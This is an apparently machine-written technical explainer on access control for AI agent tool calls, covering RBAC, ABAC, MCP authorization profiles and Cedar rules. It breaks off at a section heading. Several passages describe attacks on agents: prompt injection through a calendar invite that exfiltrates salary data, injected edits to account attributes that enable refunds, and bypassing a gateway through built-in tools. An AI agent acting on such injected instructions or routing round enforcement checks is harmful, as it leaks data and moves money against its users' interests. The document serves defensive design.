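# Role-, attribute- and relationship-based access control for AI agent tool calls

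## What has to be decided when an agent calls a tool

Access control is the part of computer security that determines who may do what to which resource, such as who may open a file, change a database record or send a payment. Operating systems, databases and websites have long applied it to people and ordinary programs. AI agents are a newer kind of client. In an agent, a large language model chooses its own steps towards a goal set by a person. The model only produces text, so it acts by writing a tool call, which is a structured request for software outside the model to read, change or send something. A component outside the model must then allow or refuse the call.

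In security engineering, a principal is any entity that can hold permissions, such as a user, an agent, a service or a single task. When an agent makes a request, several parties can be involved. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents*, a review of the field by Surapani, Kakitapelli and colleagues (2026), distinguishes the model that chooses the action, the user who asked for the task, the software that holds the credentials and the service that receives the request. Access control for ordinary software could often treat most of these as a single party.

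Suppose a company's staff share one assistant agent. Alice can view the project X folder but not the payroll folder, which Bob owns. The assistant has three tools: `read_document(doc)` returns the text of a document, `post_message(channel, text)` writes to a chat channel, and `issue_refund(account, amount)` sends money to a customer. A call to any of these tools can be harmless or damaging, depending on who requested it and what its arguments are.

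### The path of a tool call

Suppose Alice asks an agent to summarize project X's launch plan. The program that runs the agent has already given the model a list of tools, with a description and an argument format for each. The model's output names `read_document` and gives the launch plan's identifier as the argument. Many agents use the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common standard for discovering and calling tools. In MCP, the agent's side of the connection, called the client, sends the name and arguments in a `tools/call` message to the server that offers the tool. The server runs the tool and sends back the text of the plan. The client adds that text to the model's context, and the model continues.

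Two more components are needed to decide whether Alice may read the launch plan and to enforce that decision. The enforcement point intercepts the call and sends a request to the decision point, which returns allow or deny. The enforcement point then applies that decision. This division predates AI agents. *Authorization API 1.0* (Gazitt, Brossard and Tulshibagwale, 2026), an OpenID Foundation standard, defines the messages that pass between the two components. The enforcement point sends a subject, an action, a resource and optionally a context. The decision point returns true or false, and an error in evaluating a request counts as false. The standard does not specify a policy language, so the same query can go to an engine based on roles, attributes or relationships.

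An MCP message contains a tool name and some arguments, which is not yet a query of that kind. Tulshibagwale and Olivier (2026), in *AuthZen Profile for Model Context Protocol Tool Authorization*, propose that each tool's definition include a mapping. It specifies which argument identifies the resource, and which field of the caller's access token identifies the user. (An access token is a credential that travels with the request; in their examples it names both the user and the agent's software.) Under such a mapping, Alice's call would become:

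```
{
  "subject":  { "type": "user", "id": "alice" },
  "action":   { "name": "read_document" },
  "resource": { "type": "document", "id": "project-x/launch-plan" },
  "context":  { "agent": "assistant" }
}
```

If the answer is true, the enforcement point passes the call on and the tool runs; otherwise, the tool doesn't run. The OpenID Foundation (2026) approved the profile as an official working group draft in June 2026. A month later, in *Getting Cozy with COAZ*, Tulshibagwale and Olivier (2026) announced further drafts and described the remaining stages before a final version.

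The question can be phrased in more than one way. A contributor to the OpenID AuthZEN mailing list's *Updated COAZ proposal* thread gives the example of a server with a `get_file` tool. The server could ask whether the subject may call that tool, with the file's path as background information, or whether the subject may read that file. The second wording is attractive in Alice's case because the company already has a rule about who can read the launch plan, and the same rule can apply to an agent's request and a click in a browser. However, it only works if someone has specified which underlying operation each tool performs.

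The enforcement point can sit in several places, and Surapani and colleagues describe a trade-off between them. A check close to the model can use the task and the conversation but is easier to bypass, while a check close to the resource is hard to bypass but often receives little beyond a credential. Kodathala (2026) reports an example of such a bypass in *aiAuthZ*. He placed a gateway between two agent programs and their tools but left the programs' built-in file, shell and web tools switched on. The model performed the sensitive action through the built-in tools, and the gateway never received a request. The setup lacked what security engineers call complete mediation, which means that every access has to pass a check, whatever route it takes.

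### Why the model's choice is not an authorization

Authentication establishes who sent a request, and authorization establishes whether the sender may take the requested action. A valid token in Alice's name identifies her but gives her no right to Bob's folder. The identity information in a request can also be limited. The announcement of MCP's July 2026 revision by Model Context Protocol (2026) includes a sample request that carries the client's name and version, "my-app" and "1.0", which identify the software but not the person it is working for.

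A tool's presence on the model's list is even weaker evidence that a particular call is authorized. Mellafe Zuvic (2026), in *Capability Gates Are Not Authorization*, distinguishes capability gating, which determines which tools an agent has, from per-call authorization, which checks a specific call with its actual values. For example, a format check on `issue_refund` will reject an amount written as a word but pass any well-formed account number, including an attacker's. Mellafe Zuvic read the public source code of LangChain/LangGraph and LlamaIndex, which are popular frameworks for building agents, and of the Stripe Agent Toolkit, which connects agents to a payment service. All three gate capabilities, but by default none of them checks the model's argument values against a policy before the tool runs. In a test on a mock payment system, he gave LangChain a fixed model output that redirected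 a merchant's payouts to an attacker's account, and the framework's normal dispatch code applied the change. Developers can add their own checks, and Stripe's remote service may have checks that are not visible in the public code.

If the model itself checks whether a tool call is authorized, the reliability of that check depends heavily on which model is used. Kodathala put 15 models through eight attack scenarios based on real agent incidents. Among the models he evaluated fully, refusal rates ranged from 38% to 100%, and the most expensive model refused half of the attacks. Mellafe Zuvic reports a similar spread from sandboxed tests, in which 12 cheaper models attempted the unauthorized call in 60% of trials on average, compared with 19% for 15 flagship models. Both sets of tests measure what models attempt under attack and are little guide to how often real systems suffer harm. Better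 training should reduce unauthorized attempts, and Surapani and colleagues treat it as a useful first filter before an external check.

No amount of training lets a model work out from a conversation whether Alice may open the payroll folder. That fact is recorded in a permission store, and it changes when Bob shares the folder or stops sharing it. A document in the model's context might contain the sentence "Alice now has access to payroll", but the sentence does not give her access. *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents* (Zhou and Zhang, 2026) argues that retrieved information can influence a decision without granting authority. For example, an agent may properly take Bob's address from a trusted directory, but finding it there does not give the agent permission to send him anything.

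Model Context Protocol's *Tools* (2026), part of the MCP specification, describes tools as "model-controlled", meaning that the model can discover and invoke them automatically, but it also requires servers to implement access controls. Servers may shorten the tool list to match the caller's permissions. They should also check permissions again when a call refers to something an earlier call created, such as a shopping basket, because the basket's identifier is "a name, not a capability". The page also recommends that a human always be able to deny a call. This safeguard is sensible but limited. If Alice has no right to read payroll, clicking "approve" on a request to read it confirms that she wants the data but doesn't give her the right to it.

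The principle of least privilege, which Jerome Saltzer and Michael Schroeder set out in 1975, gives each program only the permissions its work requires. Surapani and colleagues apply it to agents at several levels. To summarize the launch plan, the assistant needs `read_document` but not `issue_refund`, and it needs access to one document rather than everything Alice can view. If it delegates part of the work, the second agent needs even less access. But people use agents to avoid specifying the steps, so nobody knows at the outset exactly which permissions the work will require. Zhou and Zhang add that an agent can often choose between plans that need different permissions. For example, it might process records locally or send them to a hosted service, which would disclose them to another company.

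### The confused deputy

The shared assistant has to serve both Alice and Bob, and the simplest way to build it is to give it one service account that can read both folders. Suppose Alice asks what her colleagues earn, and the model calls `read_document` on the salary file. The document server authenticates the assistant correctly, finds that its account may read the file, and returns the text, so Alice gets the salaries. No password leaked and no check malfunctioned, but the server checked only the assistant's permission when it needed to check Alice's.

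This is the confused deputy problem, which Norm Hardy described in 1988: a program misuses authority that it holds and its requester lacks. Siu, He and colleagues (2026), in *A Framework for Formalizing LLM Agent Security*, give it an exact form, with a salary example much like Alice's. Let R be the set of permitted pairs of the form (who, resource). An agent's access to a resource is a confused deputy failure when

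(user, resource) ∉ R and (agent, resource) ∈ R,

where the user is the authenticated person who started the task. By their account the agent should have acted with the user's permissions instead of its own more powerful ones.

The requester may also be another agent. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) describes a case in which an agent that lacks a permission passes its request to an agent that has it, and the second agent accepts the request as legitimate. Language models are particularly prone to accepting such requests because developers generally do not train them to question the authority of whoever sends a prompt. Model Context Protocol's *Security Best Practices* also discusses this problem in connection with MCP proxy servers.

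Testing the user's permissions as well as the agent's would have stopped Alice, but it does not cover everything that people call a confused deputy. Surapani and colleagues trace a case in which a user asks for a summary of the week's meetings, and one calendar invitation contains an instruction to send the user's salary information to an outside address. If the user is Bob, he is entitled to see the salary data, so the formula above would allow the call. In their trace, the call still fails because the task was to read a calendar, the personnel system was outside that task, and the instruction came from text that an outsider could have written. A decision point can deny the call on these grounds only if it has information about the task and its history.

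### Seven kinds of fact

Three families of access control model can supply the decision point's rule. Role-based access control (RBAC) attaches permissions to roles, and a principal gets the permissions of each role it holds. If the role "support clerk" includes refunds, everyone with that role can issue them. Attribute-based access control (ABAC) uses rules that test properties of the principal, action, resource and circumstances. A rule might let support staff issue refunds under $100 during office hours. In relationship-based access control (ReBAC), access depends on a path of relationships between the principal and the resource. Alice can read the launch plan because she is a viewer of the folder that contains it.

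What a model can do for an agent depends on the facts its rules can take into account. For the assistant's three tools, a correct decision may need any of these:

1. Which agent is calling. Alice may use both the shared assistant and an experimental one that should never touch refunds.
2. For which user. The same call on the salary file is proper for Bob and improper for Alice.
3. How that user relates to the resource. Alice is a viewer of one folder; Bob is the owner of another.
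4. What limits the delegation carries. A delegation is a grant by which an agent may use some of a user's authority, and Bob might let the assistant read payroll until Friday without letting it post anything.
5. The argument values. A refund of $20 and one of $20,000 are calls to the same tool.
6. Circumstances such as time and call count. One refund at noon is ordinary, and a fiftieth within the hour probably is not.
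7. What happened earlier, and for what purpose. Bob may read the salary file and may post to the company channel, but a post that follows the reading could publish everyone's pay.

Research papers contain similar lists, grouped differently. Surapani and colleagues describe a call by its chain of principals, operation, target, arguments, delegated scope, timing and provenance (the record of where things came from). Siu and colleagues' "execution context" includes the user's prompt, the steps so far, the agent's memory, the state of the environment, the authenticated sources and the permission graph. It covers history and purpose well but has no separate entry for the limits of a delegation.

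These facts also reach the decision point by different routes, and they are not equally reliable. The user's and the agent's identities can come from the access token. Relationships and delegation limits have to be recorded before the call. The enforcement point can read a clock and count calls, but someone has to build a component that records the agent's earlier actions. Argument values come from the model. They reliably show what will happen if the call runs, but they are much weaker evidence of anything else. In one of Tulshibagwale and Olivier's examples, a tool that looks up a customer takes the number of the support case the agent is working on as an argument, and the mapping copies it into the query's context. A rule that used that number to establish the purpose of the call would depend on the model supplying the right one, unless the decision point could check the case against its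 own record.

The standard query also does not guarantee that the facts arrive. The IETF's *AuthZEN Token Issuance* (2026) notes that only five fields are mandatory: the subject's type and identifier, the action's name, and the resource's type and identifier. The list is deliberately short so that very different policy engines can process the same request, but this means a valid query about Alice can leave out the agent, the refund amount, the time and all earlier events. Tulshibagwale and Olivier's draft fills one of those gaps by requiring the agent's identity in the context whenever an agent works autonomously.

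## Role-based access control: permissions attached to job functions

An organization's jobs change more slowly than the people who do them. Role-based access control therefore attaches permissions to roles, so an administrator decides once what a support clerk may do and then gives each new clerk that role. The idea dates from the multi-user computer systems of the 1970s. *Role-Based Access Control Models* (Sandhu, Coyne and colleagues, 1996) formally defined it. Researchers later merged that definition with an earlier model by David Ferraiolo and Richard Kuhn, and the result became an American national standard in 2004, according to NIST, the US standards agency.

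### How a role-based check works

The model has four sets: users, roles, permissions and sessions. A permission is approval to perform an operation on one or more objects, such as reading a file. A session belongs to one user, who activates some or all of her roles in it. The user assignment relation, UA, contains the pair (Alice, support-clerk) if Alice holds that role. The permission assignment relation, PA, contains (p, support-clerk) if the role carries permission p. A user can hold many roles, and many roles can carry the same permission.

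Suppose that Alice also covers the support desk. The company's roles might then look like this:

| Role | Held by | Permissions |
|---|---|---|
| `x-viewer` | Alice | read every document in the project X folder |
| `support-clerk` | Alice | issue refunds on customer accounts |
| `payroll-manager` | Bob | read every document in the payroll folder |
| `announcer` | Bob | post to the company channel |

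Write roles(s) for the roles active in session s. They must all be roles that UA gives to the session's user. The decision is then

allow(s, operation, object) if and only if some role r in roles(s) has ((operation, object), r) ∈ PA.

If both of Alice's roles are active in her session, a call to read the launch plan succeeds because `x-viewer` carries that permission. A call to read the salary file fails because only `payroll-manager` carries the permission to read it, and Alice cannot activate a role she doesn't hold. The model doesn't need a rule forbidding this call, because permissions only grant access and any call without a matching permission fails.

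### Hierarchies and separation of duty

Roles often overlap; an editor of project X, for example, can do everything a viewer can. A role hierarchy avoids listing the shared permissions twice. If `x-editor` is senior to `x-viewer`, it inherits the viewer's permissions. The hierarchy is a partial order, so for some pairs of roles, neither is senior to the other. In the 1996 model, a user may also activate a junior role without the senior one. An editor could therefore start a session as a viewer, which is useful if an agent will run in it.

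Separation of duty prevents one person from controlling every step of a sensitive process. In *Proposed NIST Standard for Role-Based Access Control*, Ferraiolo, Sandhu and colleagues (2001) define two forms, each specified by a set of roles and a number n of at least 2. In the static form, no user may hold n or more roles from the set. In the dynamic form, a user may hold n or more but may not have that many active in the same session. In their example of the dynamic form, someone who is both a cashier and a cashier supervisor must close the cash drawer and drop the cashier role before taking up the supervisor role.

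Both forms weaken when an agent is involved. The company might forbid any session from having `payroll-manager` and `announcer` active at the same time, so that nobody reads salaries and posts to the channel in one session. But Bob's assistant could read the salary file, drop the first role, activate the second and post. A cashier loses access to the cash by closing the drawer, but the assistant still has the salaries in its context after dropping the role. Parkinson, Wang and Mustafa (2026), in *Towards Elastic Least Privilege for Agent Planning*, propose a stricter constraint that takes into account every kind of access a session has ever held and lapses only when the agent's context is discarded.

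Sandhu and colleagues warn that the static form breaks down if one person has two user identifiers. An employee whose personal agent has its own identifier is close to that situation. If Alice can request expenditures and her agent can approve them, the records show two users, but Alice may be making both decisions.

### Three ways to fit an agent in

For simplicity, Sandhu and colleagues treated a user as a human being, but they noted that the concept could include "intelligent autonomous agents". The formula applies equally to both. An agent's permissions depend on whose session it runs in and which roles are active there.

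**The agent borrows the user's roles.** This takes no new administration. Alice's assistant can't read payroll because she can't, but it can do everything she can, including issue refunds. Parkinson and colleagues give a similar example from GitHub. A coding assistant that logs in with a broad, older type of access token can use about 40 tools, 16 of which can write, in every repository its user can reach. It needs only two read-only tools to summarize the open issues in one repository.

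Employees usually have far broader permissions than their work requires. Oso's *Least Privilege Research Report 2026*, a joint study with the data-security company Cyera, covered 2.4 million workers and 3.6 billion permissions over 90 days. Workers used 4% of their permissions. Many never opened the applications, but even those who took some action used only 17%. The study counted a permission as used if the worker exercised it on even one record, so it probably understates the excess for individual documents. Oso has a commercial interest in the findings because it sells access controls for agents. The data also describe people, so they show what permissions an agent would inherit from an employee but little about the roles companies design for agents.

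**The agent has a role of its own.** Companies already do this with service accounts, which are identities for programs. Noyan (2026), in *Dynamic Capability Scoping for Enterprise AI Agents*, suggests treating agents that belong to no department like service accounts, each with a fixed maximum set of permissions. The experimental agent can then have a role that doesn't permit refunds, and logs will show which agent acted. But if a shared agent's role covers both Alice's and Bob's folders, checking that role alone recreates the confused deputy.

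**The session activates only some of the user's roles.** Alice starts the assistant in a session with `x-viewer` active and `support-clerk` inactive. The assistant can read the launch plan, but an injected instruction to issue a refund fails. Sandhu and colleagues intended sessions to let a person with a powerful role leave it off until she needs it. However, they let the user change the active roles at any time. If the agent has that power too, it can switch on `support-clerk`, so a component outside the model must control activation.

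Partial activation also limits privilege only as narrowly as the administrator has defined the roles. Suppose the project X folder holds 200 documents. Summarizing the launch plan requires reading one of them, but the smallest role that covers it is `x-viewer`, so the session holds 199 permissions it doesn't need. In general, a session can hold exactly the permissions a task requires only if they are the union of the permission sets of some of the user's roles. Otherwise the user has to activate more permissions than the task requires or leave the agent unable to finish.

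### Measuring the excess in agent roles

*Empirical Evaluation of Task-Based Permission Scoping Architecture for AI Agents* (Noyan, 2026) measured this excess in an invented company with six departments. A language model labelled each of 600 written tasks with the fewest permissions the task needed, from a set of 15. Human review of a sample agreed closely with the labels. Noyan weighted each permission from 1 to 3 by risk, so an agent with all 15 scored 31 points of exposure.

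On 100 test tasks, giving each agent only its department's role removed 27.9% of that exposure. Adding a classifier, a small language model that reads the task description and predicts which permissions the task needs, raised the reduction to 84.4%. The difference comes from permissions that the role allows but the task doesn't need. For example, an engineering agent that has to summarize a single wiki page needs one permission, but its role allows twelve others.

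With the narrower permissions, the agent lacked at least one permission it needed in 23% of the test tasks. Noyan had set a limit of 10% in advance for practical use, and none of the classifier settings he tried met it. His exposure score also counts every permission removed, including those removed by mistake. The 27.9% depends heavily on his set-up, since he had one role per department and compared it with an agent that could do everything. Narrower roles would have removed more. For a company that already uses roles that broad, the more relevant figure is his estimate that the classifier removed 78.3% of the exposure left by the department roles.

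Coarse roles also interfered with rules against dangerous combinations of permissions. One of Noyan's rules removed web access from any agent that could also read uploaded files. When he applied it to whole department roles without the classifier, it blocked 28 of the data department's 90 tasks. All 28 needed web access and none needed uploaded files, but every department's role included permission to read them.

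Surveys of real companies are less precise. Alger (2026), in *Only 33% of AI Agents Provisioned With Least-Privilege Access*, reports research by a security vendor and an analyst firm in which a third of agents had least-privilege access, although 94% of respondents were confident that their agents had no more access than necessary. These figures are hard to reconcile, so respondents' confidence is a poor substitute for checking the permissions.

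### Why the number of roles multiplies

The obvious remedy for coarse roles is to cut finer ones. Suppose the company has 40 projects, 3 access levels (viewer, editor and owner) and 5 kinds of agent, and wants different permissions for every combination. It needs

40 × 3 × 5 = 600 roles.

This is an upper limit, since combinations with identical permissions can share a role. But a 41st project could add 15 roles, and distinguishing working hours from other times could double the total to 1,200. Practitioners call this growth role explosion. Evolveum's *Role Explosion*, part of the documentation for its identity-management software, warns that a company with a thousand employees can easily have a few thousand roles. *Adding Attributes to Role Based Access Control* (Kuhn, Coyne and Weil, 2010) links the problem particularly to changing facts such as the time of day.

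The number of roles multiplies because a session's permissions are the union of its roles' permissions. Suppose an administrator defines 120 project roles and 5 agent roles, 125 in all, and activates one of each per session. If `x-editor` and `coding-agent` are both active, the session can do anything that either role allows. To restrict it to what both allow, the basic model needs a separate role for each combination, which makes 600 roles. Intersecting the user's and the agent's authority would avoid this, but it is an addition to the model. A role hierarchy saves the administrator from listing shared permissions repeatedly, but it doesn't reduce the number of combined roles.

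### Parameterized roles

A parameterized role has a blank that the administrator fills in when assigning it. The company replaces `x-viewer` and 39 similar roles with viewer(p), where p is a project. The role lets its holder read any document d for which project(d) = p. Alice receives viewer(X). When her agent requests the launch plan, the decision point looks up the document's project, finds X, and allows the call.

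Making the project a parameter reduces the 600 roles to 3 × 5 = 15 templates, and a new project needs no new template. Somebody still has to record who is a viewer of which project, so most of the individual assignments remain.

This repair borrows its central step from attribute-based access control. The decision point now compares a property of the document with a value attached to the user's role, rather than only looking for a pair in a list. The decision is only as reliable as that property, so if someone files a payroll document under project X, Alice's agent can read it. The 1996 model allowed for such a test, since a permission could be as general as reading all of one department's files, with the details left to each system. McKinney notes in *Towards an Attribute-Based Role-Based Access Control System* that a more recent standard, ANSI INCITS 494, explicitly includes dynamic policies.

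Attributes can also help earlier, when administrators assign roles. *Attribute Based Administration of Role Based Access Control* (Ninglekhu and Krishnan, 2017) uses them to decide which roles an administrator may give to whom, for example by selecting everyone in one unit of the company. The access check remains role-based. Using attributes this way reduces the work of assigning 600 roles but not the number of roles.

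### Where roles work well, and the facts they leave out

Roles suit decisions that change slowly and have few possible answers, such as which tools an agent should see. When Alice's session starts with only `x-viewer` active, the server can use that role to include `read_document`, which the assistant needs, and leave `issue_refund` off the list. Roles also work well as an outer limit on less predictable controls. An attacker who can influence a task description may cause Noyan's classifier to grant more permissions than the task needs, but the classifier can only grant permissions that the role contains.

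Roles are also fairly easy for people to review. Sandhu and colleagues point out that finding a Unix group's members is simple, but finding everything the group can access may require a search of the whole file system. A role should make both easy. Kuhn and colleagues consider this kind of review critical for organizations that need to know their exposure to risk. The proposed NIST standard requires a system to list a role's users and a user's roles. Listing the permissions of a role or user is optional because many established products couldn't do it, but an auditor needs that list to know what an agent can do.

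A decision about a tool call may need any of seven facts, including the identities of the agent and the user. Basic RBAC represents either identity well, but has trouble representing both at once. A session has exactly one user, either Alice or the assistant, so recording the pair requires a combined role. Representing the user's relation to a resource requires a role for each folder or project, unless the system stores role assignments as relationships in a larger graph. Basic RBAC can express the limits of a delegation if they amount to a choice of roles. It can't express a time limit such as "until Friday". An administrator can remove the assignment on Friday, but this works only if no long-lived token still lists the role.

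Role-based access control doesn't take most argument values into account. The decision point can use an argument that names the object, such as a document identifier, but not the size of a refund, which changes neither the operation nor the object. A company could define a "small refund" permission, but another component would have to read the amount and decide which permission the call requires. The model also doesn't consider the time or the number of earlier calls.

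Sandhu and colleagues deliberately left sequences of operations out of their model. Their example was a purchase requisition, which must go through several steps before it becomes an order. They expected other controls, added on top of RBAC, to handle such sequences. Bob's agent raises the same problem. If both of his roles are active, the formula gives the same result for a post about the office party as for a post made after the agent reads the salary file.

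## Attribute-based access control: rules over properties and circumstances

The company's `support-clerk` role permits a refund of any size, on any customer's account, at any hour. Attribute-based access control (ABAC) can set narrower limits because it bases each decision on the facts of the request. *Guide to Attribute Based Access Control (ABAC) Definition and Considerations* (Hu, Ferraiolo and colleagues, 2014), which NIST publishes for US federal agencies, defines ABAC as granting or denying a request based on attributes of the subject, attributes of the object, environment conditions, and policies that refer to them. An attribute is a name with a value, such as department = finance. Environment conditions are facts that belong to neither the subject nor the object, such as the time or the current threat level.

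Researchers usually write attributes as functions and policies as logical formulas. In an example from Biswas, Sandhu and Krishnan (2016), in *Label-Based Access Control*, user u may read object o if

clearance(u) = TS ∧ ics ∈ projects(o),

where TS is a clearance level and ics is a project. More generally, a policy is a function P, and

decision = P(attributes of the subject, action, attributes of the resource, environment).

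A role can be one of the subject's attributes, so Hu and colleagues describe RBAC as in some ways a special case of ABAC. ABAC mainly adds rules that can combine many attributes with "and", "or" and "not". A single rule can require both the user and the agent to qualify, without a combined role for each pair.

Definitions differ on whether actions have attributes too. Hu and colleagues treat an operation such as "read" as a plain value, while Surapani and colleagues include attributes of the action. The difference matters for tool calls because an argument such as the size of a refund describes the action better than it describes the user, the account or the surroundings. Many systems put such values in a record of request details called the context.

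### A rule for refunds

Suppose the company moves refunds to its finance department, where Bob works. The assistant may now issue a refund if its user is in finance, the customer's account is in the user's region, the amount is at most $250 and it is office hours. The rule below is written in Cedar, an open-source policy language from Amazon Web Services (AWS). *Cedar* (Cutler, Disselkoen and colleagues, 2024) describes the language in detail.

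```
permit (
  principal is User,
  action == Action::"issue_refund",
  resource is Account
)
when {
  context.agent == "assistant" &&
  principal.department == "finance" &&
  principal.region == resource.region &&
  context.amount <= 250 &&
  context.now.toTime() >= duration("9h") &&
  context.now.toTime() < duration("17h")
};
```

The part in round brackets limits the rule to users issuing refunds on accounts. The conditions follow `when`, and `&&` means "and". Amounts are in whole dollars and hours are in UTC. Bob and account 4471 both have the EU as their region. Bob asks for a $180 refund on that account at 10:30, and a minute later the model requests another for $1,800.

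| Condition | $180 at 10:30 | $1,800 at 10:31 |
|---|---|---|
| The agent is the assistant | true | true |
| Bob is in finance | true | true |
| Bob and the account share a region | true | true |
| The amount is at most 250 | true | false |
| It is 9:00 or later | true | not evaluated |
| It is before 17:00 | true | not evaluated |
| **Decision** | **allow** | **deny** |

The second call fails because one false condition makes the whole expression false, and Cedar denies any request that no `permit` rule covers.

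It is easy to make small mistakes when turning a written policy into code. In one example in AWS's *Understanding Cedar policies*, the stated limit is "$500 or less", but the code tests `amount < 500` and so denies a refund of exactly $500.

### Where the values come from

The refund rule is only as reliable as the values it tests. Hu and colleagues assign each kind of subject attribute to an authority, which might be the security office for clearances and human resources for names. A component called the policy information point retrieves the values for the decision point. Biswas and colleagues note that an administrator may assign a value, the system may set it, or a program may derive it from another attribute, as when it calculates age from date of birth. Users may also assert values about themselves, but these are weak grounds for granting access.

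The model supplies only the amount and the account number. The policy information point uses the account number to look up the account's region in the customer database. Bob's department and region come from the staff directory, the time comes from a server's clock, and the agent's name comes from the access token.

Hu and colleagues require that people cannot change their own clearance, that requesters cannot change an object's attributes to influence a decision, and that environment values are tamper-proof. An agent with several tools can easily break the second requirement. If the assistant can also edit customer records, an injected instruction could make it change an American account's region to the EU and then issue the refund. Whoever writes the refund rule therefore has to know which other tools can change the fields the rule checks.

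The owner of an object decides who is on a simple access list, but an ABAC decision also depends on the people who maintain the staff directory, label the resources and write the rules. Hu and colleagues suggest recording information about the attributes, such as how fresh a value is or how trustworthy its source is. A rule could then block a refund if nobody has confirmed the account's region for a year.

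Some products limit which values a rule can use. AWS's *Schema constraints* describes the rules for AgentCore Gateway, a service that intercepts agents' tool calls. Each tool becomes a Cedar action, the tool's arguments appear in the context, and facts about the user can come from the access token. The resource is always the gateway, so the rule above could not read the customer account's region. A developer could add a `region` argument to the refund tool and compare it with Bob's. But the model would fill in that argument, and an injected instruction could make it enter "EU" for an American account, so the refund tool would have to check the region against its own records.

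### What attributes add for agents

Besides argument values and the time, an ABAC rule can test which version of an agent is calling. The company could let a new release read documents but not issue refunds until someone has tested it. A rule could also lower the refund limit when the security team raises the threat level. None of these changes requires new roles. When someone joins finance, the existing rule covers them as soon as the staff directory lists their department and region.

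*AgentGuard* (Luo, Peng and colleagues, 2026) describes an attribute-based system built specifically for tool calls. Its rules can refer to the agent's identity, role and trust level, the tool's properties and arguments, the address that a call would contact, and the session history. They can allow the call, deny it or send it to a person for review. The agent's own software reports the agent's identity and trust level to the central server, so rules that use them depend on the integrity of that software. The paper compares the system's features with those of other systems but reports no attack tests.

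Researchers disagree about whether rules should use tool-call arguments. *Taming Various Privilege Escalation in LLM-Based Agent Systems* (2026) proposes an attribute-based framework that avoids arguments because attackers may manipulate them. It relies on labels for tools and agents, such as whether an agent came from a verified source. The concern applies more to arguments that a rule treats as evidence, like `region` above, than to an amount that a rule limits. An attacker who controls the amount can choose $249 but can't get $1,800 past the rule, provided the enforcement point passes on exactly the values it checked. The limit doesn't show that Bob wanted the refund, though, and an attacker with an EU account could still receive $249.

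### Supplying every fact at the moment of decision

The application has to supply Bob's department and the account's region, because Cedar doesn't fetch them. It can either convert its stored data for each request or keep a converted copy up to date. Hu and colleagues warn that in a large organization, a simple request to open a document may require attributes from several places on different networks. When an agent makes dozens of calls for one task, the system repeats this work for each call unless it caches the values, in which case some will be out of date.

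Missing facts can also cause errors. If the enforcement point leaves out the time, Cedar can't evaluate the refund rule, so it skips the rule and denies the call, which is inconvenient but safe. The same omission is more dangerous in a rule that forbids something, because Cedar skips that rule too and another rule may allow the call. Cedar's validator compares rules with a declared list of attributes and their types. It catches misspelled names and rules that read an optional attribute without first checking that it is present, but it can't tell whether the values in a request are true.

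### Attributes inferred by a language model

No database records whether a particular refund serves the request that Bob typed. *MetaPermit* (Ma, Hariri and colleagues, 2026) uses a language model to infer such facts and then applies fixed ABAC rules to them. For each tool call, the model assigns values to five attributes, including the level of risk, whether the tool serves the user's goal, and whether the user's request justifies the arguments. The model must choose each value from a short list, and the system denies the call if any answer is incomplete or invalid.

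Ma and colleagues tested MetaPermit on AgentDojo and AgentDyn, two benchmarks in which tool results contain injected instructions. With the model Qwen3-235B, attacks succeeded in 26.5% of cases without a defense and in none with MetaPermit. The agent completed the user's task in 50.1% of cases with MetaPermit, down from 62.4% without it. The drop was much larger on open-ended work, such as a set of GitHub tasks where completion fell from 69% to 19%.

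Ma and colleagues also tested the inference step by giving it 95 malicious calls with injected text that revealed the rules and asked for favorable values. The text changed the risk attribute to a favorable value in 16.8% of calls, but none got through because the model still correctly inferred that the arguments didn't match the user's request. This result is encouraging, but it depends on the model inferring at least one important attribute correctly each time. They acknowledge that the rule engine can't verify the inferred values.

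The values also vary from run to run. Ma and colleagues repeated each of 50 queries 20 times with identical inputs, and all five values stayed the same for only 6% of the queries. The final decision was more stable because different values can lead to the same result, but it was identical in all 20 runs for only 42% of queries. Fixed rules removed only a small part of the inconsistency, since 32% of queries got identical decisions when the same model decided whether to allow or deny.

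An inferred attribute is safer as an extra condition than as a replacement for a recorded fact. If the company added "the arguments match the request" to the refund rule with another `&&`, a wrong inference could block a legitimate refund, but it could not raise the $250 limit or put Alice in the finance department.

Language models can also propose labels for people to verify, as in *Taming Various Privilege Escalation in LLM-Based Agent Systems*. People have time to verify the labels for a few dozen tools, but not five attributes on every call.

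### Chains of relationships

Suppose that anyone on the team that owns a folder may read the documents in it. If each document has a `parent` attribute and each folder has an `owner_team`, the condition is short:

`principal in resource.parent.owner_team`

This works for a document directly inside the team's folder. If the document is three folders down, `resource.parent` refers to the wrong folder. The administrator could add a condition for each depth, but someone might later create a subfolder deeper than the conditions cover.

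Rules can handle chains of any length in two ways. The policy engine can follow the links when it makes the decision, or the application can work out the results beforehand and store them as attributes. Rego, the language of the general-purpose engine Open Policy Agent, allows either, and its standard library has a function that finds everything reachable in a graph. Storing the results makes each decision faster but adds work whenever the structure changes. For example, moving the project X folder could require new values for all 200 documents in it.

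Cedar lets entities have parents, and its `in` operator tests membership at any depth. In an example modeled on Google Drive, Cutler and colleagues give each user a list of the folders they own, and Cedar checks whether a document is anywhere beneath one of them. An application could extend this to folders that teams own by copying each team's folders into its members' lists, but it would then have to update those lists whenever someone joined or left a team.

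Cutler and colleagues, most of whom worked at AWS, also compared Cedar's speed with that of Rego and OpenFGA, an open-source engine for relationship-based access control. They used three sample applications that all depend on chains of membership: file sharing modeled on Google Drive, code hosting modeled on GitHub, and a to-do list. For each size of application, they generated 200 random sets of data and sent 500 requests to each. These are the ratios of median decision times, averaged over all sizes:

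| Application | Cedar compared with OpenFGA | Cedar compared with Rego |
|---|---|---|
| File sharing | 28.7 times faster | 60.4 times faster |
| Code hosting | 34.4 times faster | 80.8 times faster |
| To-do list | 35.2 times faster | 42.8 times faster |

In the file-sharing application with 50 each of users, groups, documents and folders, the median decision took 5 microseconds in Cedar, 219 in OpenFGA and 676 in Rego. The 99th percentile was under 10 microseconds in Cedar, 3,012 in OpenFGA and 1,933 in Rego.

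These 2024 results are for specific versions, including Cedar 3.0.1 and Rego 0.61.0, and the set-up favored Cedar in some respects. All the data were in memory, so the times exclude retrieving the facts, which is often the harder part for an attribute-based system. OpenFGA's developers told Cutler and colleagues that its in-memory store was mainly for debugging and that they had not optimized it. Rego would have scaled much better if the application had computed the membership chains in advance. For most agents the differences would be hard to notice, since even 3 milliseconds is short compared with the time a large language model usually takes to generate a tool call.

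### Listing everything a user may see

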